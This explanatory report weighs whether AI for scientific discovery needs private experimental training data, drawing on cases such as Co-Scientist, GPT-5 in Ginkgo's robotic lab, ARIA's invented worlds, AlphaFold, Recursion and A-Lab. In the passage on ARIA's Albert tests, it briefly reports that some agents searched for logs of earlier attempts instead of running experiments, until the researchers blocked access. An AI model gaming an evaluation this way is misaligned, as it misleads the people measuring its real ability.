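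If a model improves after training on private data, the result gives much support to the claim that such data is necessary only if the gain comes from new information. If the gain comes from the training data's similarity to the test samples, it can still be valuable to Periodic, which needs to read its own samples, but it doesn't show that a model can't make discoveries elsewhere without the data. If the gain comes from ordinary specialisation, it counts against the claim, because anyone could achieve the same result with public patterns. Lila's claim that its general model beats specialised ones raises the same question about the source of the gain.

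Periodic could separate the three by training several copies of Neon's starting model. The copies would get the same amount of further training, the same reinforcement learning and the same tools, and would differ only in the diffraction patterns they were given.

| Copy | Patterns used for training | What a gain over the previous copy would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | — |
| B | Public and simulated patterns of a wide range of compounds | Ordinary specialisation |
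| C | Simulated patterns of the compounds in Periodic's samples | Closeness to the chemistry in the test |
| D | Periodic's measured patterns of the same samples | Something simulation misses, either new information or the habits of Periodic's instruments |

Copy A would get the same amount of other training in place of the patterns. Periodic would then test all four copies on its own samples and on samples from another laboratory with different instruments. If copy D beat copy C only on Periodic's samples, the likely explanation would be that it had learned the peculiarities of Periodic's equipment. If it beat copy C on both sets, it would have learned something more general about real materials from the private measurements.

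Copy C should contain only compounds whose structures are public. Periodic can't simulate a crystal's pattern until it knows the structure, and the structure of a new compound is itself a private result. Periodic could add its new compounds to copy D in a later round and measure their effect separately.

The experiment should also include a version of copy B that can search Periodic's measurements while it works. If copy D beat that version too, and its lead grew as Periodic added more measurements, that would be the first good evidence from a general model for the training claim.

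FrontierXRD is too small to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two models that each solve about half the problems. Periodic would need around 1,600 problems for each model if the models attempted different sets, and fewer if they attempted the same set. The laboratory could produce that many samples, but experts would have to establish the correct answer for each, which might take longer than the training.

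Challenge organisers could run a simpler version with little effort by asking any team with private data to submit two entries that use the same method, one trained with that data and one without it. The difference between the two scores would show how much the data helped that team, and the other entrants' scores would show how well a better method could perform without it.

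## What general models have done without a private training set

If a general model can make a discovery without first training on a private store of experiments, the strongest version of the training claim is wrong. Several reported cases come close, though the models may have seen some unpublished laboratory results, since AI companies don't disclose all their training data. But nobody has reported training these models on new experiments to prepare them for this work. The cases differ mainly in how much the model could learn from physical tests as it worked.

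### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

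No training set could have contained the answer to a problem that had been open since 1859. In February, mathematicians had tried to rule out memorisation more systematically by setting ten unpublished research problems. Aletheia, a system from Google DeepMind, solved six in the week allowed. It uses one program to write proofs and another to check them for flaws and send them back for revision.

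So a model trained on human writing can do more than rearrange what people already know. But this matters less to the training claim than it might seem, because checking a proof needs no measurements, whereas finding out whether Fedus's alloy will crack requires them. OpenAI draws the same contrast at the start of *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), saying that ideas in maths and physics can often be evaluated "without touching the physical world".

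The mathematics results fit the feedback claim quite well. Unlike Cubuk's person in a closed room, a model with a proof checker can repeatedly try things and correct them, using only computing time.

### Ideas that people tested afterwards

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, originally built on the general model Gemini 2.0, that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Some agents generate hypotheses and others criticise them. The system compares the hypotheses in a tournament, simplifies or combines the best ones, and repeats the process.

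In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés gave it a problem that his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on. Some stretches of DNA that help spread antibiotic resistance turn up in many species of bacteria, and the team had worked out how the DNA moves between species. It travels in particles resembling the viruses that infect bacteria, and these particles can pick up tails from real viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so using many kinds of tail lets the DNA reach many species.

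Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations in order of priority, and the first was the one the team had reached but not published. Penadés wondered whether someone had broken into his computer, but Google confirmed that its system had not read his files.

Google DeepMind's account doesn't mention how much of the answer had already been published. Penadés's group had published for years on these stretches of DNA, which biologists call islands. Bowring, Neamah and colleagues (2017), in *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer*, linked the islands' wide spread to their use of viral machinery. Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2018), in *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe*, reported that such islands are common across bacteria and that their DNA travels in infectious,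 virus-like particles.

In March 2025, New Scientist reported that the group had also published a paper in 2023 on how the islands take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had received that paper as input. At the time, the researchers thought an island could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also use tails floating outside cells, and only that finding remained unpublished.

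Co-Scientist therefore had a much shorter step left to make than a decade of work suggests. But the leading experts had taken years to make it, perhaps because their own assumption misled them. The case resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, where the relevant findings were public but nobody had connected them. Co-Scientist needed no private measurements to propose the answer, although only the team's experiments could show that the first explanation on its list was right.

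Gary Peltz of Stanford University used the same system to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. His team grew tiny liver-like clusters from human cells engineered to glow when they made collagen, the main material of scars (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*). The team added a drug along with a protein that causes scarring, and measured how much the clusters glowed.

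Co-Scientist proposed three targets, all proteins that affect how a cell packages and reads its DNA. Drugs against two of them, HDAC and BRD4, blocked the scarring at doses that did not harm the cells. The drug against the third did not work and was toxic. For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two other targets of the same general kind, and neither of those drugs reduced the scarring.

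Chance could easily produce the system's two successes out of three against Peltz's none out of two. If exactly two of the five targets work, someone who picks three at random will get both of them 30% of the time. The comparison may also have been unfair to Peltz. Guan and colleagues call the two human choices "other" targets, and if Peltz chose them after seeing the system's list, HDAC and BRD4 were no longer available.

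Both of the successful ideas had precedents. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a December 2024 review, cites a 2021 study of vorinostat, the HDAC drug that worked in Peltz's laboratory. In that study, vorinostat reduced the activity of collagen genes in a human liver cell line. Ding and colleagues had published *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* in 2015.

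A precedent did not guarantee success, however. Peltz chose one of the failed targets because drugs against it had reduced liver scarring in mice. The literature supported more targets than worked in these cells, and it took an experiment to show which ones did. The feedback claim is strongest in cases like this.

In a third test, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Google's researchers showed the 30 highest-ranked proposals to human experts, who chose five for laboratory testing, according to *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells. That success rate reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's, and five drugs are too few to estimate it precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. Experts also selected the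 three top-ranked hypotheses in the liver study, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*.

Killing cancer cells in a dish is also an early step, and many drugs that do it never help a patient. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the leukaemia results as evidence for the particular hypotheses tested, not as evidence that the software can run experiments or that the drugs work in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns more generally that people can mistake a proposal ready to test for a broader discovery.

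### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI went further than Google had and let a model plan each round of experiments from the results of the last. The company worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robotic laboratory in Boston can run experiments remotely, to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process produces a protein without growing living cells. Scientists mix DNA that encodes the protein with lysate, the working contents of broken-open cells, and add chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. The ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

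GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots prepared and incubated the mixtures, an instrument measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each had made, and GPT-5 received the results as a data file. OpenAI reports that after six rounds, with more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, the cost of the protein was 40% below the previous best.

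Smith, Wong and colleagues report in their technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, that the new cost was $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous best recipe. They attribute 29,527 of the mixtures to the six rounds. They say the project produced enough data for reinforcement learning but describe no such training, so GPT-5 apparently learned from the results only in context.

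For the first round, GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results, only what it had learned in training. It later suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Several of them, including ribose and a cheaper form of the building blocks of RNA, were central to the previous best recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet seen. The general model had evidently learned a good deal of useful biochemistry from public text.

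The lowest cost then fell in every round, consistent with the feedback claim. But before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and the DNA. They gave GPT-5 web access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the report describing the previous best recipe. Performance jumped, and nobody can say how much each change contributed. The fifth round is clearer evidence because it used much the same approach as the fourth and still produced cheaper mixtures with higher yields.

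The 40% figure probably overstates what GPT-5 achieved. Going by the published numbers, a litre of the reaction cost $1,676 with the old recipe and about $1,283 with the new one. Only about $65 of that saving came from cheaper reagents. The other $330 or so came from using less lysate and DNA, the most expensive ingredients. The robots added the same amounts of both to every standard reaction, so GPT-5 did not choose to use less.

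A 27% rise in yield also lowered the cost per gram. At the old yield, the new mixture would have cost about $535 per gram, 23% less than the old recipe. At the new yield, it cost $422. GPT-5's mixtures contributed to the higher yield, especially as they contained less lysate, but the better lysate and DNA may have contributed too. Smith and colleagues took the old recipe's cost and yield from the published report. Running that recipe with Ginkgo's own lysate and DNA would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

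The result may also be narrow. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test. People still had to write the robots' protocols, prepare the reagents and fix problems such as ingredients that came out of solution. However, Smith and colleagues found basic design errors by GPT-5 in only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds, one of which contained only glucose and ribose in every well.

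### Gemini and the furnace

In August 2026 a Google team described an extended version of Co-Scientist in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*. Part of the work aimed to grow single-layer sheets of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, in a semi-automated furnace. The furnace used chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react and settle on a surface as a thin film.

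Many laboratories have grown these materials, but a recipe that works in one furnace often fails in another. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's general model, adapted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes. All three materials grew at the first attempt, although papers leave out many important details and a model trained on them might have been expected to need several corrections.

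Public knowledge was enough for the project's three successes with familiar materials, but those successes don't show that experiments are unnecessary. The project also tried to find a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of layered materials that chemists usually produce with hazardous etching. That took 25 rounds of human feedback, according to TechFeed, which adds that people led the materials work. The product had a layered structure similar to the target's, but the team has yet to confirm how its atoms are arranged, so the new route may not have worked.

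In the team's biology test, the system used a small set of images of engineered *E. coli* bacteria to predict how colonies would spread at different doses of a chemical that switches on the engineered genes. Its predictions matched the researchers' unpublished measurements. Again, a few relevant results in context were enough for a task that a company might have thought required a training set.

### Connecting models to instruments

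Projects like these require a model that can operate the equipment. Connecting a laboratory's instruments usually takes specialists weeks or months, because most devices can't communicate with one another. Anthropic wants to cut this to hours or minutes with its Model Hardware Standard, which it released to a first group of users on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*).

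The standard gives each instrument a driver, which is software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into whatever the device requires. Users can also describe the device in plain language, including facts that otherwise exist only in a paper manual or a technician's memory. The driver turns these descriptions into a file for AI agents that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits apply. The system works with any company's AI model.

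Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes several early trials. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used instruments attached to three incompatible computers to test how cells or molecules respond to different doses, about three times as fast as before. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had an agent write a program to restore a laser to its exact frequency whenever it drifted. The program succeeds 99.3% of the time without human help. These are Anthropic's own examples, and they show that agents can run equipment but not that they can discover anything with it.

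If the standard spreads, many more laboratories will be able to give a general model experimental feedback, and the model will receive some practical know-how as text instead of through training. In one of the trials, at the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for a software bug until researchers corrected it. Most people with lab experience would have suspected foam sooner. Training on records of laboratory work might help with such mistakes, but adding a line to the model's instructions might also help.

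### Worlds with invented laws

When a model appears to discover something, the answer may already have been in its training data. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tried to rule this out by creating simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five of these worlds, each with about five hidden rules. They resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects, but behave unlike anything on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret so that future models can't train on them.

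A research system called Albert uses general models from OpenAI and Google. In each world, Albert starts by exploring with three to six simulated instruments. One agent then proposes competing hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the test. The cycle repeats until the agent in charge submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the records grow too long for the model to read at once, another agent summarises them.

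The two strongest models had very different results from one world to the next:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 of 5 rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 rules in each | At most 3 of 5 rules in each |

If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25. In ecology, genetics and physics, there were rules that no model found. But scores had risen a good deal over the previous six months.

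The scoring was generous. Each model had three attempts at every world, and only the best one counted, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a world on each attempt would appear to solve it 87.5% of the time. Albert also lost no points for wrong rules, so a theory with three true laws and two false ones scored the same as one with only the three true laws. In real science, researchers would waste experiments on the false laws. However, a partly correct rule earned no credit.

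In early runs, some agents searched for the logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments, and Rowstron and Chadha had to block access to the logs. The researchers also worry that if AI models helped build the worlds, the puzzles might suit AI models unusually well.

Even with these reservations, Albert is the best evidence here against the strong training claim. Nobody could have trained the models on the laws of these worlds, and ordinary scientific knowledge was often misleading. The models still found many of the rules by choosing experiments and reading the results in context. Without experiments they could have found few, if any, so the same test also supports the feedback claim.

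A simulated world is much easier to investigate than a laboratory. Several of the worlds had little or no random noise, the instruments never broke, and a short list of rules explained everything. A chemist investigating a failed reaction can't assume that the explanation is one of a few simple laws. Albert can show that a general model can discover rules from experiments, but not that it can do so with a contaminated sample and a furnace that runs 20 degrees too hot.

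Albert's second task was closer to the work of an autonomous laboratory. The task was to design an alloy by setting 40 quantities, each between 0 and 1. Every experiment returned noisy estimates of conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance. The first 15 experiments did not affect the score, but the rest reduced it. The score depended on the alloy's true quality, so a lucky measurement could mislead a model that didn't repeat it.

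Rowstron and Chadha ran each model 50 times in each of four set-ups. In the simplest, the model could use only the instruments. In the others, it could also write programs, keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs, or do both. To their surprise, the extra tools brought little automatic benefit. Some models wrote short programs to test small changes to their best alloy so far, while others wrote huge searches that ran out of time.

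When the models could write programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. If each real sample took a day to make and test, Gemini 3.1 would need about five months and GPT-5.4 about five weeks.

Rowstron and Chadha also included a conventional optimiser, which they had designed for this problem with the help of a coding tool. This comparison is useful because a well-defined numerical search may not need a language model at all. In the Ginkgo trial, Smith and colleagues compared GPT-5's mixtures with a published recipe, not with those an ordinary optimiser would have found using the same number of reactions. Even in a random search, the best result tends to improve with more attempts.

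### Discovery, optimisation and selection

The founders could rightly reply that none of the laboratory results is a discovery on the scale of a new superconductor. GPT-5 looked for the lowest cost among mixtures of ingredients that people had supplied, and Gemini regrew known semiconductors. GPT-5 also offered explanations, such as that a cheap buffer raises the yield by keeping the acidity steady, but Smith and colleagues say these still need testing.

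Periodic can't easily dismiss optimisation, though, since looking for a superconductor that works at a higher temperature is also optimisation. Its founders would have a stronger argument about the number of experiments needed. Ginkgo's robots could test thousands of protein mixtures in a round, whereas a new material may take days to make and measure. A model trained on data about such materials might need far fewer attempts. That is a reasonable argument that training on experimental data would save time and money, but it doesn't show that a model can't make discoveries without it. None of these trials included a specially trained model for comparison, so they don't show how many experiments the training would save.

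The reported successes are also a selected sample, because AI companies have as little reason to publicise failed hypotheses as chemists have to publish failed reactions. Outsiders don't know how many scientists have given Co-Scientist an unpublished problem and received only wrong answers. This selection matters little for the claim that discovery is impossible without private training data, because one counterexample would refute it. The Penadés case is probably the closest to a counterexample, if combining published findings counts as a discovery.

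The failure rate matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on a general model. Google could start to measure it by testing a random sample of the 25 leukaemia proposals that its experts passed over. If those drugs killed cancer cells about as often as the chosen five, most of the success would be due to the system, whereas if nearly all of them failed, much of it would be due to the experts' judgement.

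## Track records: AlphaFold, Recursion, A-Lab and Lila

The four programmes in this section have made very different choices about what to measure, how to record it and how to tell whether a model has learned anything useful from the data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that other scientists had measured over half a century. Recursion has photographed cells for more than a decade, A-Lab reported dozens of new materials after 17 days, and Lila counts its data in trillions of tokens.

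### AlphaFold

The shape a protein folds into largely determines what it does. Sequencing a protein is cheap, but measuring its shape can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli leads the science programme at Google DeepMind that produced AlphaFold.

Biologists have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It opened with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. At $100,000 each, replacing them would cost $17 billion, about 30 times what Lila had raised by the end of 2025. Governments and charities paid for most of the work to understand particular proteins, not to train AI.

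AlphaFold 2 combined these structures with a much larger supply of cheap data, the sequences of related proteins from many species. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75. If a mutation reverses the charge at position 20, the two repel each other, and the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the charge at position 75. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even though they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold 2 uses such patterns to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together, then places the atoms in three dimensions. It runs the predicted structure back through the network several times to refine it.

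DeepMind used the archive's structures as the correct answers in training and made further examples from the model's own output. An early version predicted the shapes of about 350,000 proteins with no known structure, and the researchers kept its most confident predictions. They then trained a new network on roughly three predicted structures for every measured one, hiding parts of the input so that the network had to reach the same answer from less information. This step is a practical example of using computation to get more out of existing data without new measurements.

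The data alone was not enough. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, beat every rival but, according to Kohli, was too inaccurate to be scientifically useful. Over the next two years the archive grew only modestly, while DeepMind completely redesigned the system. The new design may not have needed the whole archive. Ahdritz and colleagues later rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open program, OpenFold, and trained one version on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set. Early in training it was almost as accurate as a version trained on the full set, though it still had the related sequences as input.

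In 2020 DeepMind entered the redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind contest held since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for protein structures they have solved but not yet released. Entrants receive only the sequences, and assessors compare their predictions with the measured structures. DeepMind therefore did not choose the problems and could not have trained on the answers. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

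The archive's common format also helped. Every entry lists the type and position of each atom in the same way, so a program can read structures from 1985 and 2015 without interpreting the papers that announced them. Journals generally require researchers to deposit a new structure as a condition of publishing it. Since 2008, anyone depositing a structure measured with X-rays has also had to supply the diffraction data behind it, so other scientists can check for mistakes. Chemists who publish recipes for new materials have never had to meet a comparable standard.

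In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, attributes AlphaFold's success to a "highly curated, highly relevant, expansive dataset". He wants biologists to build something similar for human disease, but worries that researchers short of money will train AI on whatever data exists instead of paying to improve it.

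AlphaFold is strong evidence that a specialised model can depend on experimental data and be worth far more than that data cost. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But the decisive data was public, and the project needed no autonomous laboratory. Protein folding is also an unusually favourable problem, because genomes contain the results of what was in effect an enormous mutation experiment run by evolution. No comparable record exists for superconductors or furnace recipes.

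Even AlphaFold hasn't replaced measurement. Nangia (2025) notes in *Lila Sciences* that AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions had nearly twice the error of experimental crystal structures, which can matter to a chemist trying to fit a drug into a small pocket.

### Recursion

Recursion, a drug company founded in Salt Lake City in 2013, has been testing something close to the founders' plan for much longer than they have. Its robots grow human cells in plates the size of an index card, each with 1,536 wells. In each well, they switch off a gene or add a compound, stain the cells with fluorescent dyes that mark parts such as the nucleus, and photograph them. Scientific American reports that the company can run up to 2.2 million of these experiments a week and holds more than 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of private data.

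A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that cells which look alike get similar lists. Subtracting the list for healthy cells leaves a description of what the gene or compound changed. To compare two such changes, a and b, researchers commonly calculate

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the two changes have similar effects on the cell, and a value near −1 means they have opposite effects. A compound whose effect is opposite to that of a disease-causing mutation may be worth testing as a treatment.

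Early networks learned by predicting which gene or compound had produced an image. Recursion later trained networks to fill in the rest of an image after seeing about a quarter of it, a method closer to the pretraining of language models. In 2024 its researchers Kraus and colleagues trained such models on up to 93 million images, and the larger models and datasets were better at recovering known relationships between genes. But Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, also at Recursion, then cut the training set to about 16 million images by keeping only the genes and compounds that changed cells consistently, and reported better results with the smaller set.

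Recursion's most advanced drug, REC-4881, came from a cell-image screen. It is intended to treat familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which a faulty copy of the gene APC causes large numbers of polyps to grow in the bowel. The disease often leads to cancer and has no approved medicine. Recursion tested thousands of compounds and found that blocking two proteins, MEK1 and MEK2, made cells without working APC look healthier. Takeda had already developed REC-4881 as a cancer drug.

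Buntz (2025) reported in *Recursion’s AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial* that the drug reduced total polyp burden by a median of 43% after three months in 12 patients aged 55 or over. The reduction was larger after 12 weeks without treatment. Recursion (2025) called this the first clinical validation of its platform. In November 2026, the company and the US drug regulator agreed on the design of a final-stage trial, which should begin in the second half of 2027, according to Griffith (2026) in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*.

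The result is promising, but it comes from only twelve patients, none of whom took a placebo. It also provides little evidence about the training claim, because Recursion found the drug's effect by putting the drug on cells and photographing them. To support that claim, a model trained on millions of earlier images would have to have predicted the effect, or at least made many experiments unnecessary.

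REC-994, Recursion's first drug to finish a mid-stage trial, shows that early signals can mislead. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. In February 2025, the company reported "promising signals" after a year of treatment, with smaller lesions and better functioning at the higher dose (Recursion, 2025). By May it had ended the trial. According to Recursion, patients who switched from placebo to the higher dose had not improved, and those who stayed on that dose had done no better than untreated patients usually do. The idea behind REC-994 came from an academic screen that predates the company, so its failure is not a fair test of the value of Recursion's 50 petabytes of data.

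Recursion dropped two other programmes at the same time. The table shows the position in late 2026, based mainly on the August results in Recursion (2026).

| Drug | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| REC-994 | Leaky blood vessels in the brain | Dropped in May 2025 |
| REC-2282 | Tumours linked to the gene NF2 | Dropped in May 2025 |
| REC-3964 | *C. difficile* infection | Dropped in May 2025 and offered to other companies |
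| REC-4881 | Familial adenomatous polyposis | Final-stage trial planned for 2027 |
| REC-1245, REC-617, REC-3565, REC-4539 | Various cancers | Early trials |
| REC-7735 | Tumours with a particular mutation in the gene PIK3CA | Cleared for a first trial |

The three discontinued drugs are weak evidence that the data is useless, because most drugs fail. If one in ten drugs that enter trials is eventually approved, the chance that three ordinary candidates all fail is 0.9³, or about 73%. If better data doubled the success rate to one in five, the chance would still be 0.8³, or about 51%. A dozen or more completed programmes would be much more informative, but they would take many years.

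Some of Recursion's drugs would not be evidence for the value of its data even if they succeeded. REC-617, REC-3565 and REC-4539 came from Exscientia, a molecule-design company that merged with Recursion in 2024, and the cell images played no part in their discovery. REC-7735 also came from chemical design, and Recursion made only 242 compounds over ten months to get from the first new hit to a drug candidate. That is far fewer than its 2.2 million experiments a week, but finding a molecule for a known target is a different task from finding the target.

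Roche and its subsidiary Genentech have paid Recursion $216 million since late 2021 for access to its biology. Together, the companies mapped what happens to neurons when each gene in the genome is switched off, using some of the more than one trillion neurons that Recursion grew. In August 2026, Genentech took up its first neuroscience target from the work after laboratory tests supported it. Genentech's decision is better evidence than an investor's enthusiasm because the company has its own scientists and helped design those tests. But nearly five years after the deal, the project has not yet produced a drug for that target.

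By June 2026 Recursion had accumulated losses of $2.32 billion, but these cover clinical trials and everything else the company does, so the images themselves cost much less. BioPharma Dive reported in 2025 that Recursion had not yet delivered the faster and more successful drug discovery it promised when it raised $436 million on the stock market four years earlier. Across the field, few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials so far. They tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but that advantage may not last (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

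Recursion's practice has moved somewhat away from the training claim. Its newer software for choosing targets pairs "frontier AI reasoning" with its private maps, which suggests a general model uses the data as it runs. Recursion reports that scientists can now get insights from the maps in hours instead of weeks. Its management also talks less about data volume. On its year-end earnings call, Recursion told investors that "what really matters is data that's high quality and fit for purpose", and that it uses public data alongside its own.

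### A-Lab

In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley reported that an autonomous laboratory, A-Lab, had attempted 58 new materials in 17 days and made 41 of them. The team chose its targets from databases of calculated data, including Google DeepMind's GNoME. Cubuk, who later co-founded Periodic, was a co-author.

For each target, models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and what furnace temperature to use. Robots made the sample and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern, and software estimated how much of the target it contained. If there was too little, a planning program proposed another recipe based on the results so far and on calculated reaction energies.

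The laboratory tried only about 350 recipes. By the original count, recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 materials, and the other six needed the planning program, which used feedback from a few experiments. Public text was therefore more useful than Sun and David's criticism of text-mined recipes might suggest, although the targets were oxides and phosphates, and published recipes cover oxides especially well.

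The counts depended on the software identifying each product correctly. In 2024 Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reviewed the published diffraction patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the proposed structures fit the measured patterns poorly. They also argued that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms were disordered.

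The ordered crystal that a calculation predicts and its known disordered version have almost the same spacing between planes of atoms, so their main diffraction peaks fall at nearly the same angles. The ordered crystal has extra peaks, but these may be too weak to see. Software that looks for the ordered crystal can therefore find an excellent match to the main peaks and report success even when the sample is the known disordered compound.

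In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had used "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, but diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. If that leaves 57 targets, the success rate falls from 71% to about 63%.

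Reviewers checked the new analysis, so the correction is good evidence that the laboratory usually made something close to what it intended. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because it doesn't report how many of the 36 samples have the ordered arrangement of atoms that the calculations predicted. A chemist might accept a disordered sample as a success if the aim was the right composition, but not if the aim was a new crystal structure. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* similarly argues that a self-driving laboratory's results can support the claim that it made its targets by stated criteria, but not automatically the claim that the targets were new.

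For anyone planning to train on a laboratory's output, the disputed labels are more worrying than the dispute about novelty. Suppose 20 in every 100 attempts make the target, and the software correctly labels all 20 as successes but also mislabels 10% of the other 80. The laboratory would then record 28 successes, of which eight, or 29%, would be false. At the same rates, running a hundred times as many experiments would not reduce that proportion.

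Errors of this kind are also hard to detect using the same software that made them. If the software is consistently biased towards ordered structures, a model trained on its labels will learn the same bias, and a test set labelled by that software will count the model's mistakes as correct. Reinforcement learning could make the errors worse by rewarding recipes that produce misleading readings. Periodic's model receives only an instrument's reading and somebody's interpretation of it, though the company's founders describe nature as the judge of the model's ideas. Cubuk's experience with A-Lab may be one reason Periodic's first model, Neon, interprets diffraction patterns.

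Palgrave and Schoop's team could find the problems because the Berkeley team had published its patterns. A company that kept them private might not have learned of the errors for years.

A-Lab is still running and is trying to collect more detailed data. Its records show what went into the furnace and what came out, but not the reactions in between. Scientific American reports that a new furnace system will monitor each synthesis as it happens. Samples that end up as the same unwanted powder may have gone wrong in different ways, so one record of the full reaction could be more useful than several that cover only the start and end.

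### Lila

Nangia reports that Lila began in 2023 and had raised $550 million by December 2025. In January 2026, Beam counted "trillions of scientific reasoning and data tokens" and described a corpus that included genetic sequences. Latent Space later described the company's 10 trillion tokens as reasoning traces, not sequences, so the two totals may not measure the same thing.

There may be far more tokens than experiments. If the average trace is 10,000 tokens long, 10 trillion tokens would make a billion traces. Lila Sciences put the number of its experiments in the "hundreds of thousands" when it announced a funding round in September 2025. Even if that number had reached 5 million by July 2026, there would be 200 traces, or 2 million tokens, per experiment.

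There are ordinary explanations for this. In reinforcement learning, a model often attempts the same problem many times, and one measured answer can grade every attempt. Lila also trains its models on simulations as well as laboratory experiments, so it may have checked some answers by simulation. Both methods can be useful, but neither adds real-world measurements.

An experiment can confirm a prediction without validating all the reasoning behind it. A model might predict that adding nickel will improve a catalyst because nickel changes the acidity, when the real reason is that it roughens the surface. The experiment confirms the improvement, and the wrong explanation enters the corpus as part of a verified trace. Latent Space's account of its interview with Lila calls the model's written reasoning "an unreliable narrator" and mentions traces that collapse into repetition. Lila can easily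 remove the repetition, but a plausible false explanation is much harder to detect without another experiment.

It is also unclear how much of the model's ability comes from Lila's data. Nangia reports that Lila trains on scientific literature as well as its own results, and Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025) also describes its AI as trained on academic literature. Lila describes reinforcement learning with rewards from its laboratories, which is a form of post-training, but doesn't name the model it starts from. Beam's argument that coding models benefit from training on Shakespeare and recipes would make little sense if Lila's model had never learned from ordinary text. Lila therefore very likely post-trains a model that had already learned from the internet, but the company has not confirmed this.

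Lila's agents also use Nvidia's models. According to Lila Sciences' *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo agent toolkit*, the agents review literature with an Nvidia language model and combine Nvidia's predictions of molecular performance with predictions from models trained on Lila's data. If this combination leads to a discovery, we can't tell from the discovery alone which part was essential.

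Lila wanted catalysts for making hydrogen from water that avoid metals such as platinum and iridium, which the best-known ones contain. Latent Space reports that the model's early suggestions were boring. Later it proposed some that an expert with 40 papers in the field called "stupid", and these led to the best-performing catalysts of this kind that Lila has made. If the account is accurate, the model found something that a specialist would have rejected. Bisht and colleagues doubted that a model trained on the consensus would do this.

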